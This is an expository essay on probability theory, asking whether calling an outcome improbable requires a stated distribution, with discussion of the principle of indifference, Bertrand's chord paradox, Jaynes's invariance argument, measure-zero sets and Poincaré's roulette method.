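# Does calling something improbable require a stated probability distribution?

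## What a claim of improbability contains

Calling an outcome improbable means giving it a probability near 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. People call plane crashes, lottery wins, the constants of physics and the failures of computer programs improbable, usually without explaining where the number comes from. Mathematicians and philosophers have long disagreed over whether that explanation can be left out. An outcome has a probability only relative to what else could have happened and how likely each alternative was.

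The probability of a given sum of two dice depends on which outcomes are assumed to be equally likely. A red die and a blue die can land in 36 ways, and only one of them, a pair of ones, sums to 2. If the dice are fair and neither affects the other, that sum has probability 1/36, or about 0.028. If someone instead treats the eleven possible sums, from 2 to 12, as equally likely, a sum of 2 has probability 1/11, or about 0.091. Six of the 36 pairs sum to 7, so the first calculation gives 7 a probability of 6/36, six times that of 2, while the second gives it 1/11, the same as 2.

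The sample space is the set of alternatives over which probability is spread, here either the 36 pairs or the eleven sums. An event is a set of alternatives treated as one outcome, so "the dice sum to seven" is an event containing six pairs. A distribution assigns probability to events, totalling 1 over the sample space. The eleven sums can serve as the sample space if their probabilities run 1/36, 2/36, up to 6/36 and back down. Treating the sums as equally likely is a mistake because of the generating process, the physical or computational procedure that produces the outcome and so fixes its distribution. If somebody had drawn the sum from a hat holding eleven numbered slips, 1/11 would have been right.

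Mathematics alone doesn't determine which distribution to use. The standard axioms, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, require that no probability be negative, that the whole sample space have probability 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that these axioms leave the initial assignment open, except that the whole space gets 1 and the empty set gets 0. Assigning a probability of 1/11 to each of eleven outcomes, for example, satisfies them.

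The dice error is common enough to have a name, the equiprobability bias. Gauvrit and Morsanyi (2014) review the experiments on it in *The Equiprobability Bias from a Mathematical and Psychological Perspective*. People tend to think that sums of 11 and 12 are equally likely, although two ordered pairs give 11 and only one gives 12, and the tendency seems to grow with education in probability. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. People tend towards 50% when asked how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, but towards 1/7 when asked how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday. Both questions are about the same event, and the wording changes only the list of alternatives.

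"I either win the lottery or I don't, so it's 50/50" is a simple case of the same error, treating the listed outcomes as equally likely. Winning and not winning do make up a sample space, but the North Dakota Lottery gives the odds of winning the Powerball jackpot as 1 in 292,201,338. It also advertises nine ways to win cash, so a player who counted those and "nothing" as ten equally likely outcomes would put the chance of the jackpot at 1 in 10 for the same ticket.

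Walter Wagner, a science teacher who, according to Physics World, had sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider from starting up, used this reasoning on *The Daily Show*, an American satirical news programme. Asked about the chance that the collider would destroy the planet, he said that "it's going to either happen or it's going to not happen", so the best guess was one in two (transcript in Schneier on Security's *Mathematical Illiteracy*, 2009). Wagner had a distribution that broke no axiom of probability, but he had no reason for choosing it. A University of Richmond blog post, *The Daily Show on probability theory*, uses the exchange to illustrate how tricky it is to choose a prior, the distribution a person starts from before looking at evidence.

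A speaker also has to say which event they mean. In a textbook exercise headed *Probability of what?*, the ticket 1-2-3-4-5 with Powerball 6 has the same chance of winning the jackpot as one with scattered numbers, roughly 1 in 300 million, though many people expect the scattered one to do better. They may be thinking about whether the winning numbers will be in a row. Very few combinations are, so that event is much less likely than its opposite, even though every individual ticket has the same chance.

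### Quantities that vary continuously

A length, unlike a roll of a die, has infinitely many possible values. Suppose a machine cuts rods between 1 metre and 1.5 metres long, and any two intervals of equal width within that range are equally probable. A rod's length falls in a centimetre-wide band around 1.2 metres with probability 1/50, in a millimetre-wide band with probability 1/500, and so on. A length of exactly 1.2 metres lies inside every such band, so its probability is smaller than any positive number and must be zero. The same is true of every other exact length, so every rod the machine cuts has a length whose probability was zero.

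To compare such outcomes, mathematicians use density, which is probability per unit of length (or of area, or volume). The rods' total probability of 1 is spread evenly over half a metre, so their density is 2 per metre. A density can exceed 1 because it becomes a probability only when multiplied by a width, or integrated over the region if it varies. A rod between 1.2 and 1.3 metres has probability 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The density is 0.02 per centimetre or 2,000 per kilometre, but the probability is 0.2 in any unit. Whether these rods count as "low-density outcomes" therefore depends mostly on the unit of length.

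A change of unit at least multiplies every density by the same factor, so the ranking of outcomes survives. A change of coordinate can scramble it. By a coordinate I mean whichever quantity one uses to label the outcomes, as a chemist can label the same solution by its acid concentration or by its pH, which is logarithmic. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, take a quantity X that follows the standard bell curve (centre 0, standard deviation 1) and relabel its values as Y = e<sup>−X</sup>. The new density at a point is the old density divided by the rate at which Y changes there:

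p<sub>Y</sub>(y) = p<sub>X</sub>(x) / e<sup>−x</sup>

At x = 0, the old density is 0.399 and the rate is 1, so the new density is also 0.399. At x = 1, the old density is 0.242 and the rate is 0.368, so the new density is 0.658. The outcome at x = 1 now has the higher density instead of the lower, even though the process and the probability of every region are unchanged.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) take this further in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showing that under weak assumptions there is always a coordinate in which the density is flat, so that no outcome is less dense than another. They also stress that there are infinitely many ways to choose an event with 5% probability from a distribution. Under the standard normal distribution, the values beyond 1.96 on either side have a total probability of 5%. The interval between −0.063 and 0.063 also has a probability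 of 5%, even though the density is highest there.

The dependence of density on the choice of coordinates matters in practice because programs that search for anomalies often flag whatever has low density. Kasieczka and colleagues, who work on searches for new particles, trained two such programs on artificial data with a planted signal. Both did reasonably well in the original coordinates, but they failed in the coordinate that flattens the background and systematically discarded the signal in another. A third program, which estimated the ratio between the density of the suspect data and that of a clean reference sample, did equally well in every coordinate because the stretching factor multiplies both densities and cancels.

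### Two theses

The number in a claim of improbability can also measure different things. On one reading it is a physical chance, such as a radium atom's probability of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes. On the frequency reading it is a proportion in a long series. Kolmogorov's *The Theory of Probability* explains the probability of an event A *under conditions S* as the value near which the frequency of A stays when those conditions are realized many times. Others read probability as degree of belief, meaning either how confident a particular person is or, more strictly, how confident the evidence entitles anyone to be. These readings differ most over one-off questions. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a lecture of 1940, Richard von Mises declined to discuss the probability that Napoleon was a solar myth rather than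 a historical person, because the question belongs to no series of repeated observations, whereas someone who reads probability as degree of belief can easily give it a number.

People often confuse two theses about whether a claim of improbability needs a distribution. The content thesis is that without a distribution the claim has no definite content, so it can't be right or wrong. The justification thesis is weaker. It is that the claim has content, but nobody is entitled to make it without a distribution to support it.

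The content of a probability claim is distinct from the grounds for believing it. In *The Nature of Probability*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1958) describes a gambler who has staked money on throwing an ace. Telling him that the probability is one-sixth, Fisher says, places his throw in a reference set of possible throws, of which one-sixth are aces. The grounds for believing the claim are that a reputable maker supplied the die and took care to make it a cube with its centre of gravity in the middle. A man with a crooked die in his pocket could make the same statement, understand it fully, and be wrong.

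Fisher required three things of a correct statement of probability: there must be a measurable reference set, the case in hand must belong to it, and nobody may be able to recognize a relevant subset, meaning a part of the set that contains the case and has a different proportion. A registrar of births who knows only that a child is on the way will say that the probability of a boy is 51%. If he learns that it is a first birth, and his records show a different proportion of boys among first births, he must use that proportion instead, because the reference set is now first births.

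Von Mises went further than Fisher and held the content thesis outright. In his view, an event has a probability only as a member of a well-defined sequence, and one event can have different probabilities in different sequences. Yap (2022) quotes his maxim, "first the collective, then the probability". His best argument is that even a claim of probability zero, which looks too extreme to need a distribution, depends on one. If we throw a fair die endlessly and write 1 for each six and 0 for anything else, the share of ones settles at one-sixth. But on one common way of measuring sets of sequences of ones and zeros, those in which the share of ones does not settle at one-half have total probability zero. So the sequences the die yields all belong to a set with probability zero on that measure.

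That argument is strong against anyone who thinks he can do without a distribution, but it is a weaker case than it seems for *stating* one. Someone who points at a bent die and says "this hardly ever lands on six" has not written down a distribution, but he has picked out a process that has one. His claim is definite, and further throws could refute it. Someone who uses "improbable" to report low confidence satisfies the content thesis even more easily, because he has that confidence whether or not he can say what it rests on. He has more difficulty justifying it when someone else asks why they should share it. For a frequentist like von Mises, the main task is to specify the sequence, and after that the evidence is largely a matter of counting.

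### How fully a distribution can be specified

Much of the disagreement turns on what counts as having specified a distribution, and four grades are worth keeping apart.

The most complete way to state a probability distribution is to write a formula. The table of dice sums is one, and so is the equation of the bell curve. Anyone who has the formula can in principle work out the probability of any event, including events nobody had thought of when it was written.

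The next level down is a process that can be sampled, such as the bent die, which anyone can throw although nobody has an equation for it. The registrar's records and most other datasets are also of this kind. Le Lan and Dinh note that the true density is usually unavailable and that people estimate it from examples. Sampling is much better for estimating the probabilities of common events than of rare ones. An event with probability 1/1,000 is absent from about 37% of runs of 1,000 independent draws, so its absence from one such run is poor evidence that its probability is lower than 1/1,000.

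A speaker may instead offer a family of distributions without choosing among them. Suppose we know only that two worn dice land independently and that each shows a one with probability between 0.1 and 0.25. Then the probability of a double one is between 0.01 and 0.0625, and the speaker can fairly call it improbable under every distribution in the family.

And then there is nothing at all: no formula, no process to sample, not even a range.

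A claim can have a high grade and still be a bad one. Wagner's one in two is a complete written distribution over two alternatives, but it is worthless. The man with the bent die may well know what he is talking about, even though he has no formula. Still, a speaker who specifies nothing leaves listeners to fill in the distribution themselves, and the easiest one to think of gives every alternative the same probability.

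## Can equal probabilities serve as the default?

Pierre-Simon Laplace turned the habit of assuming equal probabilities into a theory. In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he reduced every question of chance to a count of equally possible cases, meaning cases whose existence we are equally undecided about. The probability of an event is the share of those cases in which it happens. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes restated the rule as the principle of indifference, which says that if we know of no reason to predict one alternative rather than another, they have equal probability relative to that knowledge. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, describes the principle as a supposed a priori truth, one that doesn't depend on observation.

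If the principle of indifference held without restriction, nobody would have to state a distribution. A speaker could list the alternatives and admit to knowing nothing about them, and each would then have the same probability.

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, gives a short argument for treating equal probabilities as the default. He takes the probability of a proposition to measure how much reason someone has to believe it. Anyone with more reason to believe A than B has a reason to prefer A, so someone with no reason to prefer either must have equal reason to believe both. Huemer thinks this is nearly true by definition, apart from the assumption that amounts of reason behave like quantities. Critics who think some bodies of evidence are too different to compare will reject that assumption.

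He also argues that people who refuse to assign any probability before the evidence arrives will never be able to assign one. The probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e is P(h and e) / P(e), and if P(h and e) and P(e) have no values to begin with, further evidence can't supply them. This is a good argument for starting with some distribution, but not for starting with equal probabilities in particular.

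The principle has also had successes. *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973) cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who had no data on how often gas molecules take up a given position or speed, but predicted the viscosity of gases by working out which cases to treat as equally possible. His result for how viscosity depends on density looked contrary to common sense until experiments confirmed it. Card players also use the principle when they bet money on calculations that treat every deal as equally likely.

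It is less clear that ignorance is why equal probabilities work. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that dice give equal chances because we make and roll them to do so. Players shuffle cards for the same reason. Someone who offered the usual odds without knowing whether anybody had shuffled the deck could lose a lot of money. Maxwell's example is better evidence because nobody had arranged the molecules to produce equal chances, but it took experiments to show that he had counted the right cases.

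### The cube factory

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. We know nothing else about the factory, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, gives two answers. If we spread probability evenly over the possible side lengths, the answer is 1/2. But a side of at most half a foot means a face area of at most a quarter of a square foot, so if we spread probability evenly over the possible areas, the answer is 1/4. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, uses volume instead. Halving the side divides the volume by eight, so the answer becomes 1/8.

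To see where these answers part company, we can use the rule that converted X to e<sup>−X</sup> in the previous section. It works for any Y = g(X), provided that g is smooth and either always rises or always falls. If g′ is the rate at which Y changes with X, then

p<sub>Y</sub>(y) = p<sub>X</sub>(x) / |g′(x)|

This is the change-of-variables formula. It holds because a narrow band of X values and the matching band of Y values contain the same outcomes, so they have the same probability. For the cubes, let the side s be uniform between 0 and 1, with density 1. The face area is a = s², which changes at the rate 2s, so its density is 1/(2s), or 1/(2√a). Integrating that from 0 to 1/4 gives 1/2, the same as the probability that the side is between 0 and 1/2. Anyone who settles on one distribution can therefore restate it in terms of area or volume without changing any probabilities. The contradiction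 comes from applying indifference again, to the area. Someone who knows nothing about the sides knows nothing about the areas either, so the principle supports a uniform distribution over area as much as one over side length.

| Quantity assumed to be uniform | Resulting density of the side s | Probability that s is at most 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 1 | 1/2 |
| Face area | 2s | 1/4 |
| Volume | 3s² | 1/8 |

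If s<sup>k</sup> is uniformly distributed, the probability of the smaller cubes is (1/2)<sup>k</sup>. Since k can be any positive number, choosing k can produce any probability strictly between 0 and 1. With k = 10, the probability is about 1 in 1,000, so a speaker could call the smaller cubes improbable without having learned anything about the factory.

Seeing how the factory makes its cubes could settle which quantity is uniformly distributed. If a worker spins a dial to choose the length of each cut, the side length may well be uniform, but if a machine pours out a random quantity of wax and presses it into a cube, the volume may be uniform instead.

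### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published a geometrical problem of the same kind in 1888. A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle, and Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If the circle has radius 1, that side has length √3 and passes at a distance of 1/2 from the centre. Chords farther from the centre are shorter, so a chord is longer than the side exactly when it passes less than 1/2 from the centre.

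One way to draw the chord is to spin a pointer at the centre twice, mark where it stops on the rim each time, and join the two marks. With the triangle turned so that one corner sits on the first mark, its corners divide the rim into three equal arcs. The chord is long only if the second mark falls in the arc opposite the first, which has probability 1/3.

Another way is to pick a direction at random and lay a ruler at right angles to it, at a distance from the centre chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The distance is less than 1/2 half the time, so the probability is 1/2.

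A third person might throw darts that land evenly over the disc, and draw the chord whose midpoint is at each hole. The chord is long if the dart lands within 1/2 of the centre. That region covers a quarter of the disc's area, so the probability of a long chord is 1/4.

If d is the distance from the chord to the centre, the pointer gives d a density of 2/(π√(1 − d²)), the ruler a density of 1 and the darts a density of 2d. All three procedures are easy to carry out, and each spreads probability evenly over a different quantity.

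Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed because an instruction to choose at random among infinitely many cases is not specific enough. But similar disagreements arise with finite lists. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) constructs versions in which the sample space is a finite set of equally likely chords, and doesn't claim to resolve the puzzle. Two made-up examples show the disagreement. Joining every pair among twelve evenly spaced points on the rim gives 66 chords, of which 18 are long, or about 27%. Drawing eight evenly spaced parallel chords in each of twelve directions gives 96 chords, and half of them are long. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret Bertrand's result as a proof that outcomes that are equally likely under one set of labels need not be equally likely under another.

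### Jaynes's reply

Jaynes thought that Bertrand's question had one right answer, 1/2, and that it could be worked out from what Bertrand left unspecified. He pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. Bertrand didn't mention the size of the circle, its exact position or the direction from which anyone is watching. Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on any of these. He agreed that indifference between events is dangerous, because intuition about which events to treat alike is unreliable. He proposed indifference between *problems* instead, so that two problems about which we have the same knowledge must get the same probabilities.

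He starts with rotation. Two observers facing different directions have the same problem, so the midpoints of the chords must be distributed the same way in every direction. The pointer, the ruler and the darts all meet this condition, but it doesn't determine how far from the centre the chords fall.

For scaling, write F(x) for the probability that a chord of a circle of radius 1 passes within x of the centre. Draw a smaller circle inside it with the same centre and radius a. To pass within ax of the centre, a straw must hit the smaller circle, which has probability F(a), and must then pass within a fraction x of that circle's own radius. If the smaller circle poses the same problem as the larger one, the second step has probability F(x). Hence

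F(ax) = F(a) F(x)

and the only continuous solutions that rise from 0 to 1 are F(x) = x<sup>q</sup>, with q some positive number. Jaynes reaches the same family through a differential equation. The ruler has q = 1 and the darts have q = 2, but the pointer doesn't fit. It puts 1/3 of chords within 1/2 of the centre, so it ought to put 1/3 of 1/3, or about 0.11, within 1/4. The actual figure is about 0.16. A rain of straws could match the pointer on a circle of one size, but not on the smaller circle inside it.

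Finally, we slide the circle sideways by a distance b. If a straw's chord had its midpoint at distance r from the old centre, the straw is now at distance |r − b cos θ| from the new one, where θ is the angle between the slide and the line from the old centre to that midpoint. For parallel straws, the slide adds or subtracts the same amount, so a band of distances moves but keeps its width. The band contains the same straws, so it must also keep its probability. Bands of equal width must therefore be equally probable wherever they lie, which is true only if q = 1. Chords drawn by the dart method are sparser towards the centre of their circle. If straws fell in that pattern, a circle slightly to one side would have its sparse region off-centre.

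That leaves 1/2, and Jaynes notes that the sliding argument would have been enough without the scaling one. He and a colleague, Charles Tyler, also tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with his prediction.

Jaynes didn't think his ignorance had made the straws fall as they did, and he accepted that a precise machine could produce any distribution on a given circle. He had shown that any departure from his prediction must produce different results on different circles. Someone who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to produce such departures consistently. This is a good argument about clumsy throwers, but it relies on a fact about how the straws are thrown. If the machine replaces the thrower, the prediction may fail, even though someone unaware of the change would be just as ignorant as before.

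The method also fails to settle the cube problem. Side, area and volume correspond to q = 1, 2 and 3, and scaling rules out none of them. A cube factory has no obvious equivalent of sliding the circle. Jaynes acknowledges the same difficulty in a similar puzzle from von Mises, about a mixture of wine and water that is at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is uniform, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is uniform. Jaynes suspected that such problems leave so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy every invariance.

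### Did Jaynes answer Bertrand's question?

Shackel objects that Jaynes solved a different problem. The sliding argument works because one straight line crosses many circles, as with straws on a floor, so choosing a chord in one circle also chooses chords in its neighbours. Bertrand asked about a chord of a circle, and nothing in his question links the choice in one circle to the choice in another. Someone who spins a pointer separately at the centre of each circle will get a probability of 1/3 for every circle, whatever its size or position.

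Alon Drory, in a paper quoted in R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015), goes further and argues that the same three symmetries can yield each of the classical answers and others. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) takes the principle of indifference to require only that the distribution of the chord stay the same under rotation, and proves that any probability from 0 to 1 is then a permissible answer to Bertrand's question. On this view, the principle can rule out distributions but doesn't always leave only one.

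Louis Marinoff argued in 1994 that Bertrand had run several questions together, each of which has a clear answer once we know how the chord is to be drawn. Van Fraassen had already objected to this kind of reply. The principle of indifference was meant to turn an incomplete description into a definite problem, and if somebody has to tell us which quantity is uniform, we no longer need the principle. Shackel agrees, and adds that we can sensibly ask about "random choice in general". He compares this to asking the way to the riverside, a single question that may have several answers. Unlike two routes to the river, two different probabilities for the same chord can't both be right, so the comparison is weak, but van Fraassen's objection doesn't depend on it.

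Shackel also tries to eliminate the answer of 1/4, but his objection applies equally to the other two methods. He objects that the midpoint method gives the whole set of diameters probability zero, because every diameter has the same midpoint, the centre. He thinks this is unacceptable for such a substantial set of chords. The other methods also give the diameters probability zero, since they produce a diameter only if the ruler gives a distance of exactly 0 or the two pointer marks are exactly opposite each other.

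Someone who doesn't know which method to use could be indifferent between the methods and average their answers, which Shackel calls meta-indifference, but they would still have to choose a distribution. There are infinitely many distributions over chords, so the average requires a distribution over those distributions, and he sees no natural candidate for the uniform one. Different choices give different averages, and applying indifference to those choices would only move the problem up another level.

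*Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) defends averages of this kind against him, while accepting that his critique is pertinent in several respects. It describes a chord by its position x along a diameter of length 2, so long chords have x between 1/2 and 3/2, and considers every density that x might have. *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026) maintains that the average is unique once the space of possibilities has its natural measure of area. But it concedes most of the critics' case by proving that indifference, however one applies it, can't create a notion of size where none was given, and by concluding that a solution must first specify a physical way of drawing the chord.

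Another proposal is to replace indifference with the maximum entropy principle, which selects the most spread-out distribution compatible with the known facts. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, find that it does no better than indifference on the chord problem and creates a new paradox. Shackel's 2024 book, also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, proposes a more general principle about knowledge that would limit where indifference applies.

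### Huemer's restriction

Huemer wants to keep indifference but restrict the quantities it applies to. Under his Explanatory Priority Proviso, we should spread probability evenly over the most basic alternatives in the order of explanation. Causes come before effects in this order, for example, and parts come before wholes.

In one of his examples, somebody draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue and green marbles, then makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Treating the lamp's two states as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 that it is on, while treating the three colours as equally likely gives 1/3. Most people prefer 1/3, and the proviso explains why, since the draw determines the state of the lamp.

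A harder example is Sue's 100-mile drive, which took between one and two hours, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. If the duration is uniformly distributed, the probability that the drive took at most an hour and a half is 1/2. If the speed is uniformly distributed, the probability is 2/3, since finishing in that time requires an average of at least 66.7 miles per hour. Huemer chooses 2/3, because over a fixed distance the speed causes the duration.

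But speed has causes too. Suppose Sue drove with the engine at constant power, and that the power needed rises with the cube of the speed, as it roughly does when air resistance dominates. If power is uniformly distributed over its range, the probability is about 0.80. Huemer recognizes that we often don't know which level is most basic, and suggests using the most basic one we are aware of. The answer would then change whenever someone thought of a deeper cause, even if they learned nothing else about the drive.

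The cube factory is harder still. The side, face area and volume of a finished cube exist together, and none of them causes the others. One could argue that the edges come first because their length determines the volume, or that the volume comes first because the factory has to supply the material before shaping it. Smithson says it isn't obvious to him how the proviso applies here, and Huemer himself allows that where no quantity is more basic, the probability may be indeterminate. If we knew how the factory worked, we might be able to say which quantity came first, but we would then also know something about the generating process.

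Huemer uses the proviso mainly to defend learning from experience. Suppose an unknown process produces either A or B each time. If every sequence of results is equally likely, the probability of another A is 1/2 however many A's have come before, so we learn nothing from observation. If instead the process has a fixed chance of producing A, and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of another A after i A's in a row is (i + 1)/(i + 2). After 98 A's, it is 0.99. Laplace had used this second approach, which gives the Rule of Succession, and Huemer prefers it because the chance explains the sequence.

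He acknowledges that this depends on a view of nature. Anyone who thinks that laws and chances merely summarize what happens will put the individual events first, and the proviso will then favour the sequences. Another difficulty, raised by Smithson, is that the argument assumes the chance stays the same over time. A sceptic can add the hypothesis that the chance is stable up to the latest observation and zero from then on, which fits a run of A's equally well. Huemer's more general argument allows for unstable chances, but Smithson replies that it works only if we divide up the possible laws suitably. People who estimate an AI's likely goals by counting the possible ones must similarly choose what to count.

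### Infinite ranges

The cubes and the chord each allow more than one uniform distribution, but the positive integers allow none. Suppose that every positive integer had the same probability p. If p were 0.001, the first 1,001 integers would have a total probability above 1, and any other positive p would also push the total above 1 once enough integers were included. If p were zero, the total would be zero, because the standard axioms include countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up even when the list of events is endless. This argument doesn't apply to the rods from the previous section, because no list, even an endless one, can contain all the lengths between 1 and 1.5 metres.

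The real line has the same problem as the integers. It can be divided into an infinite list of intervals of length 1, and a uniform distribution would have to give them all the same probability. In terms of density, a constant height over an infinite length gives a total area of either zero or infinity, but the total must be 1. Physicists who call a constant of nature improbable because it could have taken any positive value have the same problem.

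Every probability distribution over the positive integers favours smaller integers, in the sense that there is some number N for which the result has at least a 99% chance of being N or less. Yet all but finitely many integers are larger than N.

When people say that half of all integers are even, they usually mean natural density, which is the limit that the fraction of even numbers from 1 to N approaches as N grows. For N = 101 the fraction is 50/101, and the limit is 1/2. But this depends on taking the numbers in their usual order. If they are ordered 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every positive integer still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers approaches 1/3. Other orders can give any share from 0 to 1.

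Some sets have no natural density even in the usual order. Exactly one-ninth of the numbers up to 999 begin with the digit 1. The share rises to about 56% by 1,999, falls back to one-ninth by 9,999, and keeps rising and falling this way without ever approaching a limit.

Natural density also breaks countable additivity, since each integer has density zero while all of them together have density 1. Some people are willing to give up that axiom. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, whom Shackel quotes, held that nobody had ever really justified it. Without the axiom, we can give every integer probability zero and the whole set probability 1, but the even numbers could still have any probability. We could add a requirement like Jaynes's, that probabilities stay the same when we add 1 to every number. Adding 1 turns the even numbers into odd ones, so each set must then have probability 1/2.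 The requirement still doesn't determine the probability that a number begins with the digit 1, and "adding 1" already assumes the usual order.

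## What can be said with less than a full distribution

Many sound claims that something is improbable don't require the speaker to write out a complete distribution, even though indifference can't be relied on to fill in a missing one. Some are true under so many distributions that there is no need to pick one. Others need only a variance, a run of trials, or a comparison with a distribution somebody already has. All of them still assume something about probability.

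### Claims that hold for every density

Mathematicians often say that a random square matrix is invertible. A square matrix is a square grid of numbers, and it is invertible unless its determinant, a particular polynomial in those numbers, equals zero. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc. If a is not zero, the determinant is zero only when d equals bc/a. If the four numbers have a joint density, the probability that d takes exactly that value is zero.

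*The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof of a theorem that covers matrices of every size. The theorem applies to analytic functions, which equal a power series near each point and include all polynomials. Unless such a function is zero everywhere on a connected region, the points in that region where it is zero have a total volume of zero. Where the function is zero but its slope isn't, the points form a smooth surface, which has zero volume. Where the slope is also zero, the same reasoning applies to the function's derivatives, which can't all be zero at one point unless the function is zero everywhere.

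The determinant is a polynomial in a matrix's entries, and it isn't zero everywhere, since the identity matrix has determinant 1. The set of matrices that aren't invertible therefore has zero volume, so its probability is zero under any density.

Relabelling doesn't change this result, unlike the probabilities in the cube factory, because a smooth change of coordinates keeps sets of zero volume at zero volume. Bertrand's pointer, ruler and darts give different probabilities for long chords, but all three give diameters probability zero.

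The claim still assumes that the distribution has a density, and it may not have one. If we fill a two-by-two grid with zeros and ones by tossing a fair coin, 10 of the 16 possible grids are not invertible. A square table with a duplicated row is never invertible. The theorem also doesn't limit how often the determinant comes close to zero. If all four entries lie between 0 and 0.01, the determinant is always within 0.0001 of zero. Claims that hold for "almost any" distribution over the constants of physics, or over the goals an AI might learn, likewise depend on which distributions they cover.

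Topologists define negligible sets without using a distribution. A set is nowhere dense if every region, however small, contains a smaller region that doesn't overlap the set. A set is meagre if it is the union of an infinite list of nowhere dense sets. These definitions need only a notion of which points are close together, so "meagre" looks like a way to say "improbable" without mentioning probability.

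But a meagre set can have probability 1. In the space of endless sequences of ones and zeros, two sequences are close if they share a long opening. The sequences whose share of ones stays between 0.4 and 0.6 from the thousandth digit onwards form a nowhere dense set, because we can extend any opening past the thousandth digit with enough ones to push the share above 0.6, and no sequence that starts this way is in the set. The same is true for the millionth digit or any other starting point. Every sequence whose share of ones settles at one-half belongs to one of these sets, so all such sequences together form a meagre set. Yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. If we read the sequences as binary numbers between 0 and 1, every density on that interval also gives them probability 1.

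Showing that a set is meagre establishes something about its topology, but its probability could still be anything from 0 to 1, so topological rarity is not a weaker form of improbability.

### Why roulette is nearly fair

Claims about zero volume yield only probabilities of 0 and 1. In *Science and Hypothesis*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré shows how to get a probability close to 1/2 from very little information. He considers a roulette wheel with equal compartments, alternately red and black, and a ball that goes round many times before it stops. He doesn't know how hard anyone will throw the ball, so he assumes only that the distance it travels has a continuous density.

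If a red compartment and the black one beside it each have width w, and the density across the pair ranges from m to M, then each compartment's probability lies between mw and Mw. The two probabilities therefore differ by at most (M − m)w. When the compartments are narrow, a continuous density changes little across each pair, so each red compartment has nearly the same probability as its black neighbour. Adding up all the pairs gives each colour a probability of nearly 1/2.

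We can put a figure on "nearly". The differences M − m can't add up to more than the total rise and fall of the density curve. If the curve rises to a single peak of height H and then falls away to zero, that total is 2H, so

|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ 2Hw

Suppose the wheel has 36 compartments and we measure distance in turns, so that w is 1/36. If the peak is no higher than 0.4 per turn, about the height of a bell curve with a standard deviation of one turn, the probabilities of red and black differ by at most 0.022, so red has a probability between 0.489 and 0.511. Someone who can repeat a throw to within about a tenth of a turn might have a peak of 4 per turn, which raises the limit on the difference to 0.22. With a peak of 40, the limit exceeds 1 and is useless. This is expected, because someone that precise could aim for red.

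A faster spin helps because variations in speed then spread the ball's stopping point over more turns, which lowers the peak. In *Microequiprobability*, Schwarz illustrates this by drawing a curve of spin speeds and shading the speeds that lead to one colour. The shaded stripes are narrow, so they take up about half the area under any reasonably smooth curve.

According to *Poincaré's Odds* (2012), Johannes von Kries worked out the foundations of this method at least ten years before Poincaré, though without a precise proof. Later mathematicians weakened Poincaré's assumptions. *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) gives the modern version. If a wheel starts at angle Y and turns at speed X, its position after time t is tX + Y, less any whole turns. As t grows, the distribution of that position approaches the uniform one whenever X and Y have a joint density,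 even one that isn't continuous. But the time this takes depends on the density. We could invent a density concentrated around the speeds that lead to red for any actual wheel and any fixed length of spin. To say anything about that wheel, we have to assume that the density changes fairly little between speeds that lead to neighbouring compartments.

Poincaré saw the same difficulty when he applied the method to the minor planets. If a planet starts at longitude b and moves at speed a, its longitude at time t is at + b. For any continuous density over a and b, the average of sin(at + b) approaches zero as t grows, and so do the other averages that would reveal bunching. He concluded that the planets must by now lie nearly evenly around the zodiac. But if every planet had started at b = π/2 − at for some particular t, they would all have the same longitude at that moment. Their starting values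 of a and b would have had to lie on a peculiar, tightly wound curve. Poincaré called this extremely improbable and admitted that he had to explain why. He argued that there was no reason for the unknown cause of the planets to have placed them on a curve so regular and yet so complicated. He thought the underlying belief in continuity was hard to justify, but considered science impossible without it.

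The method therefore needs a small probabilistic assumption to produce probabilities. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, says that it "requires some probabilistic materials to work with", and finds them in the degrees of belief that a reasonable person would start with. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, thinks the arbitrary functions are of little philosophical use, and looks for physical probability in the dynamics of the system. The assumption is easier to defend for a casino than for the planets, because people have watched a great many throws, and anyone who could control which compartment the ball landed in would have won a lot of money or been banned.

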